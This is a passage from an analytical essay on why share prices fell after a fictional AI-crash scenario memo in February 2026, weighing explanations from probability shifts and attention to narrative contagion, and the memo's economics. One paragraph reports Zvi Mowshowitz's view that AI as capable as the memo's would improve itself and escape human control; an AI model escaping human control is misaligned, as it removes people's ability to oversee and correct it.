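The calculation is crude. It allows for only two outcomes, a crash to 4,960 or no change, and it attributes the entire fall to the memo despite the tariff and other news that day. It also doesn't discount the 2028 index level to its present value. If investors demand a return of 8 percent a year, 4,960 in June 2028 is worth only about 4,140 in February 2026, and a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the perceived chance of a crash, instead of 3.7, would explain the fall. Losses also hurt more in a slump, when people may lose their jobs as well. If investors value a dollar one and a half times as much in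 a crash, the original 3.7 points shrink to about 2.5. Using the memo's worst case of 3,500 would instead reduce the 3.7 points to 2.1. Each of these corrections reduces the change in belief needed to explain the fall.

Readers who learn no new facts may still change their estimate of the probability because they knew the parts of the argument but had not connected them. Suppose an investor sees a 20 percent chance that AI ruins enough software companies to cause heavy loan losses, and a 20 percent chance of a recession among office workers. If she thinks these are unrelated, she puts the chance of both at 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Then she reads a scenario in which the same AI agents cause both. If she now thinks the recession would accompany the loan losses half the time, the chance of both rises to 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), although neither has become more likely by itself. In the memo, Citrini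 describes this kind of connection by calling the financial system "a daisy chain of correlated bets". According to StationLM, Van Geelen told the Odd Lots podcast that investors are most uncomfortable when they "can't see the bear case at all".

However, a small rise in the chance of a general crash cannot explain the falls in the shares that the memo most plausibly affected. If that chance rose by 3.7 points, no company should have lost more than about 3.7 percent, because even a share that would become worthless in a crash would lose only about that much now. American Express lost 7.2 percent, Capital One 8.8 percent and DoorDash more than 6 percent. Investors who sold these shares because of the memo must also have feared narrower dangers. For example, a 14-point rise in the chance that AI agents will halve the value of American Express would lower its share price by 7 percent and hardly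 affect the index.

Investors also did not follow the memo's timeline. In the memo, the S&P 500 first climbs close to 8,000, as van Geelen pointed out in the interview, so someone who trusted its dates would have bought an index fund in February, planning to sell in October after a gain of about 16 percent. If enough people planned to sell in October, others would sell in September to get out ahead of them, and the peak might never come. Selling in February makes sense for an investor who takes the predicted fall seriously but doesn't trust the dates.

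Kalshi's betting contract on the scenario seems to offer a direct reading of the probability. According to Kalshi, traders at first put it at around one in ten, and by late March at over 30 percent. By the simple calculation above, a rise of 20 points should lower the S&P 500 by 5.6 percent. But the contract opened on 25 February, two days after the fall it might have explained, and its price is a poor guide to what investors in shares believed, partly because an ordinary financial crash could also trigger a payout. Even the memo's crash would narrowly miss the contract's condition on share prices, which requires a fall of more than 30 percent from the level at which the contract opened. (The memo's scenario would still pay out, through unemployment, San Francisco house prices and the labour share.)

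The contract also ties up money until July 2028. Someone who bets against the scenario at 10 cents risks 90 cents to earn 10, a return of 11 percent over more than two years. A speaker on Odd Lots said a money market fund would probably pay about as much. Few people therefore have a reason to push a low price lower. By mid-June, when the price was 29 cents, trading had nearly stopped. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) reports almost $26 million in trading since the contract opened but less than $900 in the latest 24 hours.

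### Old news with a new audience

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, is the classic case of a company whose shares rose on old news. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times reported on two drugs EntreMed was developing, Angiostatin and Endostatin. The drugs cut off a tumour's blood supply, and in mice they had made large tumours shrink and then disappear. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52.

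Very little in the article was new. Huberman and Regev point out in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* that Nature and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had reported the breakthrough more than five months earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's chief financial officer attributed the stock's rise at the time to greater awareness of the company's research, not to new findings.

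The share price had reacted only modestly to the original report. It rose 28 percent to $15.25 on the day of EntreMed's announcement in November 1997, but had lost all of that gain by the Friday before the Times article. The article raised the price by 330 percent in a day and added $509 million to the company's value, as CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) reported that evening. CNNfn also reported experts' warnings that the drugs might not work in people and could be more than a decade from sale. Much of the rise soon disappeared, but in the following three weeks the shares closed above $30, still about two and a half times the old price. Huberman and Regev call the rise permanent and attribute it to enthusiastic public attention.

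Their case is less clear-cut than it looks, because the Times article also attributed to James Watson, the Nobel laureate, a prediction that Judah Folkman, the scientist behind the drugs, would cure cancer within two years. In a letter to the paper, Watson denied having said so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*, though he did call the research "a remarkable step forward". Readers that Sunday could reasonably have treated such an endorsement as news. Something similar may apply to Citrini, which is known for recommending the shares of companies that gain from AI. Fahrutdinov lists Nvidia, Alphabet, Macronix and MediaTek among its holdings and notes that critics had accused van Geelen of being too optimistic. Investors learn more when someone with that record describes how AI could cause a crash than when a habitual pessimist does.

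If attention drives prices, shares in the companies a text names, especially obscure ones, should move most, and they should move as soon as trading opens. EntreMed's shares did both, quadrupling in price. Shares in other companies with similar drugs rose much less that week. Sugen, for example, gained 20 percent in one day. But in February 2026, companies the memo named did little worse than similar ones it left out, and the S&P 500 opened flat.

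Attention also had less power to move American Express and Mastercard than EntreMed, because both companies were already well known and followed by hundreds of analysts and fund managers. And attention produces buyers more easily than sellers, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share, while only people who own it or are willing to short it can sell. EntreMed shows that repeating known facts can move a price a long way and keep it there, but it is an imperfect model for a fall in the shares of some of the largest companies in the world.

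### Guessing what other investors will do

An investor can also sell because of a memo she considers nonsense, if she expects other investors to sell. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice of all the entrants. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses which faces the others will pick, knowing that they are also guessing what everyone else will choose. Keynes argued that investors who may have to sell within weeks are in a similar position, because the price they get depends on other people's opinions at that moment and not on what the company earns in ten years.

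A share price can fall even when no holder thinks the share is worth less. Suppose every holder thinks a share is worth $100. If most of them sell today, the price will drop to $94 for a while, but someone who sells first can get $99. An investor who must cash out this week, and who thinks the others will sell with probability q, expects to get 94q + 100(1 − q) dollars if she waits. This is less than $99 whenever q is more than one sixth, so she will sell first even though she thinks the share is worth $100.

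The important quantity in this example is q, and publicity can raise it much more than private reading can. A fund manager who reads the memo alone at home learns nothing about her rivals' plans. But if she knows that they have read it, and that they know she has, she has to consider that each of them may sell for fear that the others will. Some of the commentary on the day describes this sort of reasoning. Peter Atwater, who has written two books about confidence and moods in markets, called the selling "pure fantastical fear". He also called it "contagious", with each investor selling because others were, as Greenberg reports in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*

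This account explains the timing better than the others do. On Sunday night few investors could tell how many of their rivals had seen the memo, but by late Monday morning everyone on Wall Street could tell that it had been widely read. The account also predicts a quick rebound, because more patient investors can buy at $94 something they think is worth $100. The S&P 500 did recover all of Monday's loss by Wednesday, but card companies recovered more slowly, which fits the account less well.

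Publicity alone cannot explain the fall, though, because it grew all week as banks and economists published replies. By then everyone knew that everyone had read the memo, yet the index was rising. Perhaps the replies coordinated investors in the other direction by showing each of them that most experts thought little of the scenario. But an account that uses the same publicity to explain both a fall and a rise is hard to test. Testing it would require knowing what investors thought other investors believed, which prices alone cannot show. Researchers could have surveyed investors about this on Monday morning.

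### Why some stories spread

The economist Robert Shiller has argued since 2017, under the name "narrative economics", that popular stories help cause booms and slumps and that economists should study how they spread. He borrows a model from the study of epidemics. It divides people into those who have not yet heard a story (S), those who are interested enough to pass it on (I), and those who have lost interest. Each day,

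newly interested people = c × S × I

people who lose interest = r × I

where c measures how easily the story passes from one person to another and r how fast people tire of it. The story spreads as long as c × S is greater than r. Suppose that each interested person tells three others before losing interest. At first all three are new to it, so one reader leads to three, then nine, and after ten rounds to 59,049. Once two thirds of the possible audience have heard the story, only one of the three is new. Each person who loses interest then has just one replacement, and the epidemic is at its peak.

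In Shiller's account, small details can decide whether a story spreads. His best-known example is the Laffer curve, the idea that a cut in tax rates can raise tax revenue. The idea was old, but it became famous with an anecdote about the economist Arthur Laffer drawing the curve on a restaurant napkin. People remember and repeat stories about particular people, and they often attach a familiar name to an idea to make it easier to pass on.

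The memo has many such details. A trader can retell in one sentence the story of the Salesforce manager who ends up driving for Uber, which is harder to do with a ten-point fall in the labour share. Because the memo names companies, the listener also knows which shares to sell. Ten days before the memo, UBS strategists warned that loan defaults could end the AI boom. Their warning closely resembled the memo's financial chapters, but it had no characters and did not cause the same alarm. The comparison is rough, since banks write mainly for their clients and Citrini made its memo free to everybody.

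Details can also make a story more convincing than it deserves to be. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason. This is a logical error, because a break for any reason includes a break after an invasion. The invasion made a break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. A reader of the memo could make the same mistake. This is the main difficulty with the earlier example of the investor who connects software defaults with a recession. She may have noticed a real link or been persuaded by a well-told story, and her selling would look the same in either case.

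Stories may also follow prices instead of moving them. Atwater often says that "stories follow mood", and according to Greenberg, he thinks investors embraced wild narratives to justify selling, just as they had a year earlier to justify Nvidia's rise. Van Geelen made a similar point on Odd Lots, saying that much of what passes for foresight in markets is people "justifying historical moves with new narratives". He was criticising the habit, but in his own memo he tried to explain the falls since January. If prices came first, the memo spread so well partly because investors had already lost money and wanted to know why.

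| Explanation | Shares that should move most | When | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome seems more likely | Those the outcome would hurt, whether or not the text names them | As soon as investors have read and considered the text | The fall lasts until new evidence changes the odds |
| Attention | Those the text names, above all obscure ones | At the next opening of the market | Part of the move fades with the attention |
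| Guessing others' reactions | Those that investors expect others to sell | When investors realise that their rivals have read the text | A quick rebound as patient investors buy |
| A contagious story | Those that come up when people retell it | Gradually, as the story spreads | The effect lasts as long as people believe the story, even after they stop discussing it |

### Investors and Martians

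Krugman's comparison with Orson Welles's 1938 broadcast is mainly a point about mood. The Depression was not over, the economy had just suffered a relapse, and Americans could see war coming in Europe, so some of them were ready to believe the worst when they heard an alarming radio programme. He thinks investors in February 2026 were on edge for similar reasons, with tariff policy in turmoil and a widespread fear that President Trump might attack Iran. On this view, the same memo would have had little effect in calmer times. The idea is plausible and fits the three weeks of selling that came before, but there is no way to test how calmer investors would have reacted that Monday.

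The comparison fails because the two audiences believed different things. The listeners who packed churches and fled their homes thought that Martians had landed, whereas the investors who sold American Express knew that the events, set in June 2028, were invented. They had to judge how likely something similar was, which they could not check by direct observation. An investor can also profit by selling ahead of a panic she considers unfounded, while fleeing makes sense only for someone who believes in the Martians. Selling a share is cheap, too, and she can buy it back the next day.

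Some confusion remained about the difference between a scenario and a forecast. Van Geelen complained that "you can put something in all caps" and people still won't read it. He thought much of the criticism was aimed at a prediction he had not made. Like listeners who tuned in late to Welles, though to a lesser degree, readers who skipped the preface might well have been misled, raising their estimate of the scenario's probability by more than its authors intended.

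The 1938 panic may have been smaller than is commonly believed. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers exaggerated it because they were losing advertising to radio. Financial journalists may have had a different reason to exaggerate the Citrini scenario's effect, since a market crash caused by fiction makes a better story than a 1 percent fall with four or five causes.

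### News of AI's dangers before the memo

Investors usually want extra return for holding shares that do badly in bad times. If they had worried for years that AI might cause a slump, shares more exposed to that risk should have earned more on average. Economists call such a risk "priced". Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for this extra return in the decade before the memo.

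Shen selected 7,787 articles that contained at least one word for AI and one for risk from 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles published from 2016 to 2025. Their share of the total rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.7 percent in 2025, so the paper's regular readers would have known about AI's risks before the memo. A statistical program sorted the selected articles into 18 topics by the words they had in common. Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with AI's dangers and matched the rest to categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. Four categories had enough matching news to study: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and a broad category for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses.

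For each category Shen measured how much more coverage there was each day than the previous days would have led one to expect. The next step was to estimate how strongly each company's shares responded to these surprises:

share's return = α + β × surprise in AI-risk news + effects of the usual market factors

Shen estimated β from the previous three, six or twelve months of daily returns, then checked whether shares with a high β earned more in the following month.

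Only misinformation gave a consistent result. In the main version of the test, the fifth of shares with the highest β outperformed the fifth with the lowest by 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month after adjustment for the usual factors, or about 6 to 7 percent a year. In a second kind of test, the estimated premium was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions for misinformation, but in none of the 90 estimates for the other three categories.

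The "misinformation" label is misleading, however, because all the news in that category came from a single topic, about elections, government policy and regulation. Coverage peaked with events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen concludes that investors probably earn the premium for bearing uncertainty about AI policy. Even that result is somewhat fragile. The gap in sensitivity to this news (β) between the top and bottom fifths of shares shrank to about a twentieth of its size in the month after Shen formed the groups. Without the adjustment for other factors, the difference in returns was too small to rule out chance.

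The missing premium for socioeconomic harm is the finding that matters most for the memo. It fits the probability calculation's assumption that investors had given almost no weight to a slump caused by AI, which would have left plenty of room for the memo to change their minds. But the evidence is thin. Shen's category combines job losses with data centres' use of electricity and water, and data centres were behind its largest peaks in 2024 and 2025. News of a huge new data centre may be good for chip makers and bad for others, so the effects could cancel out, as Shen says. Shares may also have reacted to the news when it came, even without a premium. And the data end in December 2025, a month before the AI scare trade began. Extending them would be worthwhile because Shen's method matches news from Friday to Sunday with Monday's returns, which a study of the memo would need to do.

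### Did the authors stand to gain?

Alap Shah, who co-wrote the memo and contributed the idea for it, is chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. After share prices fell, he told Bloomberg Television that the fund generally had "a set of shorts out against businesses" it expected AI to disrupt and owned many semiconductor shares, according to the Taipei Times. The memo did not disclose that Shah's fund would profit if shares in companies like those in the scenario fell. Its acknowledgements mention "Alap Shah of LOTUS" without explaining what Lotus is, and Citrini Research states in the preface that the "sole intent" was to model a neglected scenario.

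Leaving out Lotus's positions was a real failing, whatever the law requires. Readers judge a worst case partly by asking why its author chose it, and a line disclosing the positions would not have weakened the memo. The replies only partly answer the charge. Van Geelen's denial of short positions covers only three of the companies in the memo and applies to Citrini, not Lotus. He also said that Citrini's model portfolio was quite unprepared for a financial crisis. Shah openly described the short positions on television but did not name the companies. He said the reaction was "definitely larger" than the "small reaction" he had expected, so he did think the memo might move prices a little.

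American law allows much of this. Brokerage analysts must disclose their financial interests in the companies they cover, but this rule does not cover independent newsletters. The general ban on securities fraud covers false statements and half-truths, but silence alone usually violates it only if the author had a duty to speak. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, has no rule against trading right after publishing an opinion, according to Institutional Investor's *Accused Short Seller Andrew Left Fights Back*, and short sellers commonly do it.

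The case in that article, against Andrew Left, shows where the limits are. Left runs Citron Research, which has no connection with Citrini despite the name. According to the SEC (2024), he would take a position in a company, tell his readers about it, recommend that they trade in the same direction, and often predict a share price. The SEC alleged that he then traded against his own advice and made about $20 million. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department accused him of lying about the companies themselves. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Left guilty of taking part in a fraud scheme and of twelve counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. Three lawyers, Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), conclude in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, written before his expected appeal, that the government may treat false statements about an investor's own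 trading, incentives and independence as a crime.

Shah's conduct, as far as he has described it, differed from Left's. The memo contains no recommendation to sell and no price target for any company, and its authors made no claim about Lotus's trading that could be false. A prosecutor might call the words "sole intent" a half-truth, but they describe the purpose of Citrini's essay, and it would be hard to prove that they misled anyone about a trade. The case would look much more like Left's if Lotus had secretly bought back its shorted shares on Monday while Shah told the public that they had further to fall, but nothing in his interview suggests that this happened.

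The positions also cannot explain the fall. A fund pushes a share's price down when it shorts it, but Lotus had done that before the memo came out. To take its profit, it has to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up. New short sales on Monday could have added to the decline, but the companies in the S&P 500 lost more than half a trillion dollars in value that day, far more than one technology fund's trading could cause. Lotus may not have profited much on Monday, since American chip makers fell too, though Asian ones rose to records on Tuesday.

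Lotus's interests could have influenced what the memo said more than the effect it had. The fund was betting against companies that AI might disrupt and was invested in chip makers, and the losers and winners in the memo are similar. But people who believe an argument tend to write about it and invest in it, so the similarity does not show whether Shah's positions shaped his views or followed from them.

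## Is the scenario's economics sound?

Most economists who replied to the memo raised few objections to its account of software companies and delivery apps, but they disputed the step from there to a deep recession. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, separates a microeconomic thesis about which industries and jobs AI will disrupt from a macroeconomic thesis about how this would affect the whole economy. He takes no position on the first and thinks the scenario's crash is unlikely. He also complains that Citrini never sets out a model of the economy, so readers cannot see which assumptions produce the crash. They have to infer the assumptions behind each step, and some steps require much stronger assumptions than others.

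### How fast can companies replace people?

Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published the best-known rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the memo. He starts with the labour market at the time. Unemployment was 4.28 percent, the recruitment site Indeed carried 11 percent more advertisements for software engineers than a year before, and builders were hiring for data centres. Flight also cites the Real Time Population Survey, which asks working-age Americans how often they use generative AI. He reasons that if AI were about to displace people, the share who use it at work every day should be climbing steeply, but it was "unexpectedly stable".

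Citrini can fairly answer that most of the damage in the memo comes later, because companies set their 2026 budgets before they know what coding agents can do and revise them only in the middle of the year. Still, the job advertisements are some evidence against the scenario. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns the memo's spiral into equations and expects displacement to show up first as jobs that companies never advertise. Advertisements for software engineers were rising, though after a steep fall since 2022. The survey is weaker evidence because it measures how many people use AI, not how much work they do with it. It counts an employee who asks a chatbot for one email the same as one who leaves twenty agents running overnight.

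Flight argues more broadly that companies adopt technology in an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then quickly as it gets cheaper, and slowly again when the remaining buyers have less to gain. He thinks commentators confuse AI that helps improve itself with an economy that adopts AI ever faster: "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption."

An S-curve can be steep, though. Chen uses one as well:

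share of automatable tasks that companies have automated = D/(1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

D is the ceiling on the share of tasks automated, t₀ is the date when adoption is fastest, and κ sets the speed of adoption. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/κ years. In the middle of Chen's range, AI can eventually do 60 percent of all tasks and companies hand over 80 percent of those, so the ceiling is 48 percent of all tasks. If the climb takes ten years, automation peaks at about 5 percent of all tasks per year. If it takes two years, the peak is about 26 percent per year. The curve's shape is a reason to expect displacement to level off, but it does not show whether workers will have time to adjust.

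Flight argues that AI adoption will be slow, citing the cost of reorganising companies, regulation and history. Citrini replies that threatened companies adopt AI fastest because they have no choice. This is believable for a software supplier that is losing customers, but much less so for a hospital. As Albrecht (2026) points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a hospital cannot replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review. Van Geelen himself concedes much of Flight's case when he guesses that the disruption would take 5 to 15 years.

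The other limit Flight describes is computing power, because replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more of it than companies use today. That demand would push up its price, and companies would stop replacing people in any task where AI cost more than the person. At the memo's prices, that point is far away. An agent at $200 a month costs $2,400 a year, so its price would have to be 75 times as high to match a product manager's $180,000 salary.

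But the memo's prices are hard to reconcile with its other numbers. In the memo, the median American's use of AI grows tenfold in about three months, to 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, and TSMC's chip factories are nearly full, yet agents keep getting cheaper. Citrini explains this by saying that small models can run on phones and laptops. Those models may be enough for comparing the prices of protein bars, but they are less likely to be enough for running a department's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*, expects computing costs to soar on this timetable and to rule out many of the uses Citrini describes.

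Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks the memo leaves out the main consequences of the AI it describes. The memo's best agents are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He thinks AI this capable would soon improve itself and escape human control, which would be a far bigger problem than mortgage defaults. He therefore considers the scenario nearly impossible at its stated pace, and sets the larger danger aside to discuss its economics.

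### Where do the lost wages go?

Ghost GDP in the literal sense, output that never circulates, cannot exist, because every dollar a customer pays is income to somebody. Albrecht notes that if Citrini's cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, somebody owns the cluster and collects what customers pay for the work. In the memo's own example, a company that switches to AI cuts its payroll by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. Half of the lost wages become revenue for AI suppliers, and the other half become profit or savings for customers.

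Flight adds that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it. Under the rules of national accounting, output cannot keep growing while total demand collapses.

These rules exclude less than the critics suggest. They hold even in a depression, because when people buy less, companies produce less and pay out less, so output and income fall together. Output could therefore grow in 2026 while technology companies build data centres, and real GDP could then shrink for two quarters in 2027, as the memo describes. Citrini's mistake is to claim, in its passage on tax receipts in 2028, that "the output is still there" and merely bypasses households, since companies soon stop making what nobody buys.

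Accounting also cannot show whether the people who receive the income will spend it. The economist Alex Imas had worked on that question before the memo came out. Patel introduces him in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* as a University of Chicago professor and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an imaginary island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the production of both, and the workers earn nothing. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so the island produces 200 items although its machines could produce 10,000.

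His model works with two spending rates. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. If m is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of income, and A is the spending that people would do whatever their current income, then

output = A/(1 − m)

Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, and 62 percent of all income is spent on consumption. If spending that doesn't depend on current income is 38, total output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. If AI cut the labour share to 5 percent, the share of income spent on consumption would drop to 23.5 percent. Even if lower prices raised the other spending from 38 to 40, output would still fall to about 52.

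The memo's fall in the labour share, from 56 to 46 percent, is far smaller, but in the same model it still cuts output by about 15 percent, more than three times the fall in American output in the recession of 2007 to 2009. It lowers m from 0.592 to 0.522. If output starts at 100, A is 40.8, and output falls to 40.8/0.478, or about 85.

So this economy can shrink without wages nearly disappearing, but only because Imas openly assumes, to keep the first version of the model simple, that the money owners save is never spent or invested. At the old level of output, the drop in m means workers and owners together spend $7 less out of every $100. If somebody else spends that $7, output does not fall. Normally, when people try to save more, interest rates drop and companies borrow the savings to build things.

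Albrecht thinks that the memo's data centres do this, and calls them the opposite of a demand collapse. By Flight's figures, however, AI investment was running at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, and a gap of 7 percent of GDP is about $2.3 trillion. In the memo, the big technology companies are still spending $150 to $200 billion a quarter, and part of that pays for chips made in Taiwan. Because this spending is barely higher than it already was in 2026, it cannot fill a new gap. AI investment would have to more than quadruple, or other companies would have to build much more.

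A company that expects weak sales has little reason to expand, however cheap the loan. In Imas's extreme case, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. He considers that unrealistic, and output settles at about 37 instead. The memo's smaller shift would require investment of about 22 percent of output. That would be a big change in a few years but not an absurd one, since China has invested over 40 percent of its output for two decades.

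Fornaro and Wolf find that the risk of a slump comes late in an AI boom. Early in their model's boom, companies invest heavily to use the new technology, which raises the interest rate that keeps everyone employed. Later, weak spending by workers pulls that rate down, perhaps below zero, where a central bank runs out of room to cut. In the memo, by contrast, the slump arrives within about a year, while bond yields are still above 3 percent.

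Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), by Tyler Cowen, answers "No." Cowen argues that if AI is that good, people will have remarkable new things to buy and invest in, and that hoarding makes sense only when the prospects for both are miserable. Imas similarly doubts that owners would ever have enough of everything, since earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games. He concludes that the shift of income from workers to owners will probably slow growth but not reverse it. He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which low wages leave the young with little to save, so the capital stock shrinks and the economy declines, but over generations rather than the scenario's two years.

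Another kind of crash is easier to produce with the formula. If companies decided that AI would not be profitable and stopped investing in it, A would fall by about 2 and output by about 5 percent, assuming the same spending rates as before. The economist Marco Annunziata, who dismissed the memo as badly reasoned fiction, thought investors were really worried about a similar problem, that AI would earn returns too slowly to justify the money going into it. Krugman also notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

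### Cheaper goods and old debts

Insurance, travel, software, food delivery and estate agents all get cheaper in the memo, and Citrini counts every case as a loss. In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro considers what buyers gain. He asks the reader to imagine two married nurses who keep their jobs, as most people do even when unemployment is 10.2 percent. They pay less for nearly everything, so their real income rises. They take a better holiday or renovate the house, which creates work for people who have nothing to do with AI. Mowshowitz makes the same argument about companies, for which cheaper business software is in effect a tax cut.

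Citrini's partial answer is that displaced office workers also push down real wages in manual jobs. That may well happen to Uber drivers, since a former product manager can start driving after a short registration, but she would need years of training to become a nurse. If prices are falling throughout the economy, real wages fall only in jobs where pay in dollars falls even faster.

Barro also finds a contradiction that is hard to resolve. Customers in the memo rush to AI because it saves them so much money, yet the gains go to the owners of AI, who can't keep money they have already passed on to customers through low prices. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic could take a lasting cut of what agents buy, because an agent that finds the cheapest delivery app can also find the cheapest agent. Where AI replaces $100 of labour, he expects companies to pay $70 for the AI for a month or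 two at most, then $7, then 70 cents. For the labour share to fall as far as it does in the memo, something other than the AI itself has to stay scarce and expensive. Cowen suggests energy and data centres, and the memo's winners, such as Nvidia and GE Vernova, fit that explanation better than its AI companies do.

Prices may also not fall at first. Fornaro and Wolf conclude that automation initially raises inflation. Companies need fewer workers, so real wages have to drop for everyone to stay employed. Employers rarely cut wages in dollar terms, so the drop has to come through higher prices.

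When prices do fall, debts stay the same. Take a household that earns $100,000 and pays $25,000 a year on its mortgage, which leaves $75,000. If prices fall by 10 percent and its pay does not, the remainder buys 11 percent more than before. These are Barro's nurses. If pay falls by 10 percent as well, the household has $65,000 left, which buys about 4 percent less than before, although its real income has not changed at all. In general,

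fall in prices needed to stay even = fall in pay × income/(income − debt payments)

Here that comes to 13.3 percent. The more a household owes, the more prices must fall relative to its pay. The economist Irving Fisher argued in 1933 that debt had deepened the Depression because people sold things to pay it off, which drove prices down and made the remaining debt harder to repay.

Falling prices therefore do harm only when the people whose pay falls owe a lot of money and the central bank lets the general price level drop. Krugman likewise accepts that AI could cause a recession if the losers carried so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence that they carried that much. Citrini's best reply is its chapters on private credit and mortgages, which are almost entirely about this risk and which Krugman's column does not discuss.

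The private credit part of that reply is stronger. Software companies bought with borrowed money are hurt by AI and deep in debt. The mortgages are sounder than Citrini implies. A family that paid 20 percent down on a million-dollar house in San Francisco owes at most $800,000, and after the memo's 11 percent fall the house would be worth $890,000. If they lost their jobs, they could sell it and repay the bank. As Mowshowitz says, there is no real problem until prices drop below the debt. But a second year of the same decline would bring the house down to about $792,000, less than the original loan, so Citrini has some reason to worry about the direction of prices.

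### Could governments respond in time?

Citrini claims that AI improves faster than politicians can agree on a response. In the memo, Congress has still passed nothing seven months after the crash, in a presidential election year and with a tenth of the workforce unemployed.

Recent history makes a slow government response hard to believe. In 2008 Congress approved a bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman Brothers' collapse, and in March 2020 it approved payments to most households within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. A commenter on a copy of Citrini Research's memo on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the tax authorities still have bank details for a large share of Americans from those payments, and thought the hard part was political will.

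Citrini answers that politicians accepted Covid deficits of 15 percent of GDP because everyone knew they were temporary, while workers displaced by AI might need support permanently. That is a serious political point, but in economic terms the comparison favours the critics. During the pandemic the government handed out money while the economy was producing less, which pushed up prices. Mowshowitz notes that the economy in the memo can produce much more than before, so the government could print money to stop prices falling and repair the tax system later. Readers of his essay objected that AI companies can move profits to tax havens more easily than workers can move their wages. American states are more constrained, as Citrini mentions, because they cannot print money. In the memo, investors start to doubt the bonds of states that depend on income tax.

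Citrini also argues that interest rate cuts cannot give a product manager her job back. But to stop the spiral, a government only has to keep people spending, and a monthly cheque does that even if the recipient never works again. She would still be much poorer than before, which is worrying but not a reason to expect a crash. Fornaro and Wolf, who expect inflation early on, prefer to subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. Either measure makes workers cheaper to keep, holds prices down and supports workers' incomes. Regulators could also help by waiting. In the memo they tighten the rules for life insurers in the middle of the crisis, but Mowshowitz thinks they would be much more likely to let a troubled insurer keep operating.

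Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction" in a Bloomberg interview on 24 February, according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. He also said it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", PYMNTS reported in *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He argued that AI would either raise production, incomes and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise. Fornaro and Wolf's model includes a third outcome, a slump in which productivity rises while output falls. They do not predict this slump, but Yared was wrong to rule it out on accounting grounds.

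Governments have a much poorer record with slow decline. Cowen worries about a repeat of the Rust Belt, the old industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast, where jobs disappeared over decades and many people did not move to where the new ones were. No single month looked like an emergency. If AI displaces office workers over fifteen years instead of two, Citrini's doubts about politicians become more convincing, but the crash in its scenario becomes less plausible.

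### New jobs and the Engels' pause

Economists usually answer fears of automation by pointing to history. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Flight writes that Keynes was right about productivity, but that people chose to buy far more instead of working far less. Citrini accepts this history but argues that it doesn't apply to a general AI, which could also do the jobs that new demand creates.

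Albrecht replies by citing comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing what they are least bad at. Suppose that AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person does in an hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. More therefore gets done if the care is left to people, even though AI is better at both.

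The logic is correct, but it guarantees only that people can find work, not that the work will pay enough to live on. In this example, an hour of AI does ten hours of human care. If an hour of AI costs $1 to rent, nobody will pay a human carer more than 10 cents an hour. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI is worth $200 for writing code, the carer can charge up to $20. Comparative advantage protects wages only while computing stays scarce, so Albrecht's argument depends on Flight's. Workers have firmer protection in jobs where customers want a human being or the law requires one.

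Chen models a race between the tasks that AI takes over and the new ones it creates for people. Depending on how fast each happens, the labour share holds steady, falls to a new level or collapses. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. It cannot settle the argument with Citrini because Chen assumes from the start that each further improvement in AI creates fewer new tasks than the last. The boundary between a fall and a collapse is also doubtful. In the short version of the proof, the formula for stability implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, the reverse of Chen's stated result.

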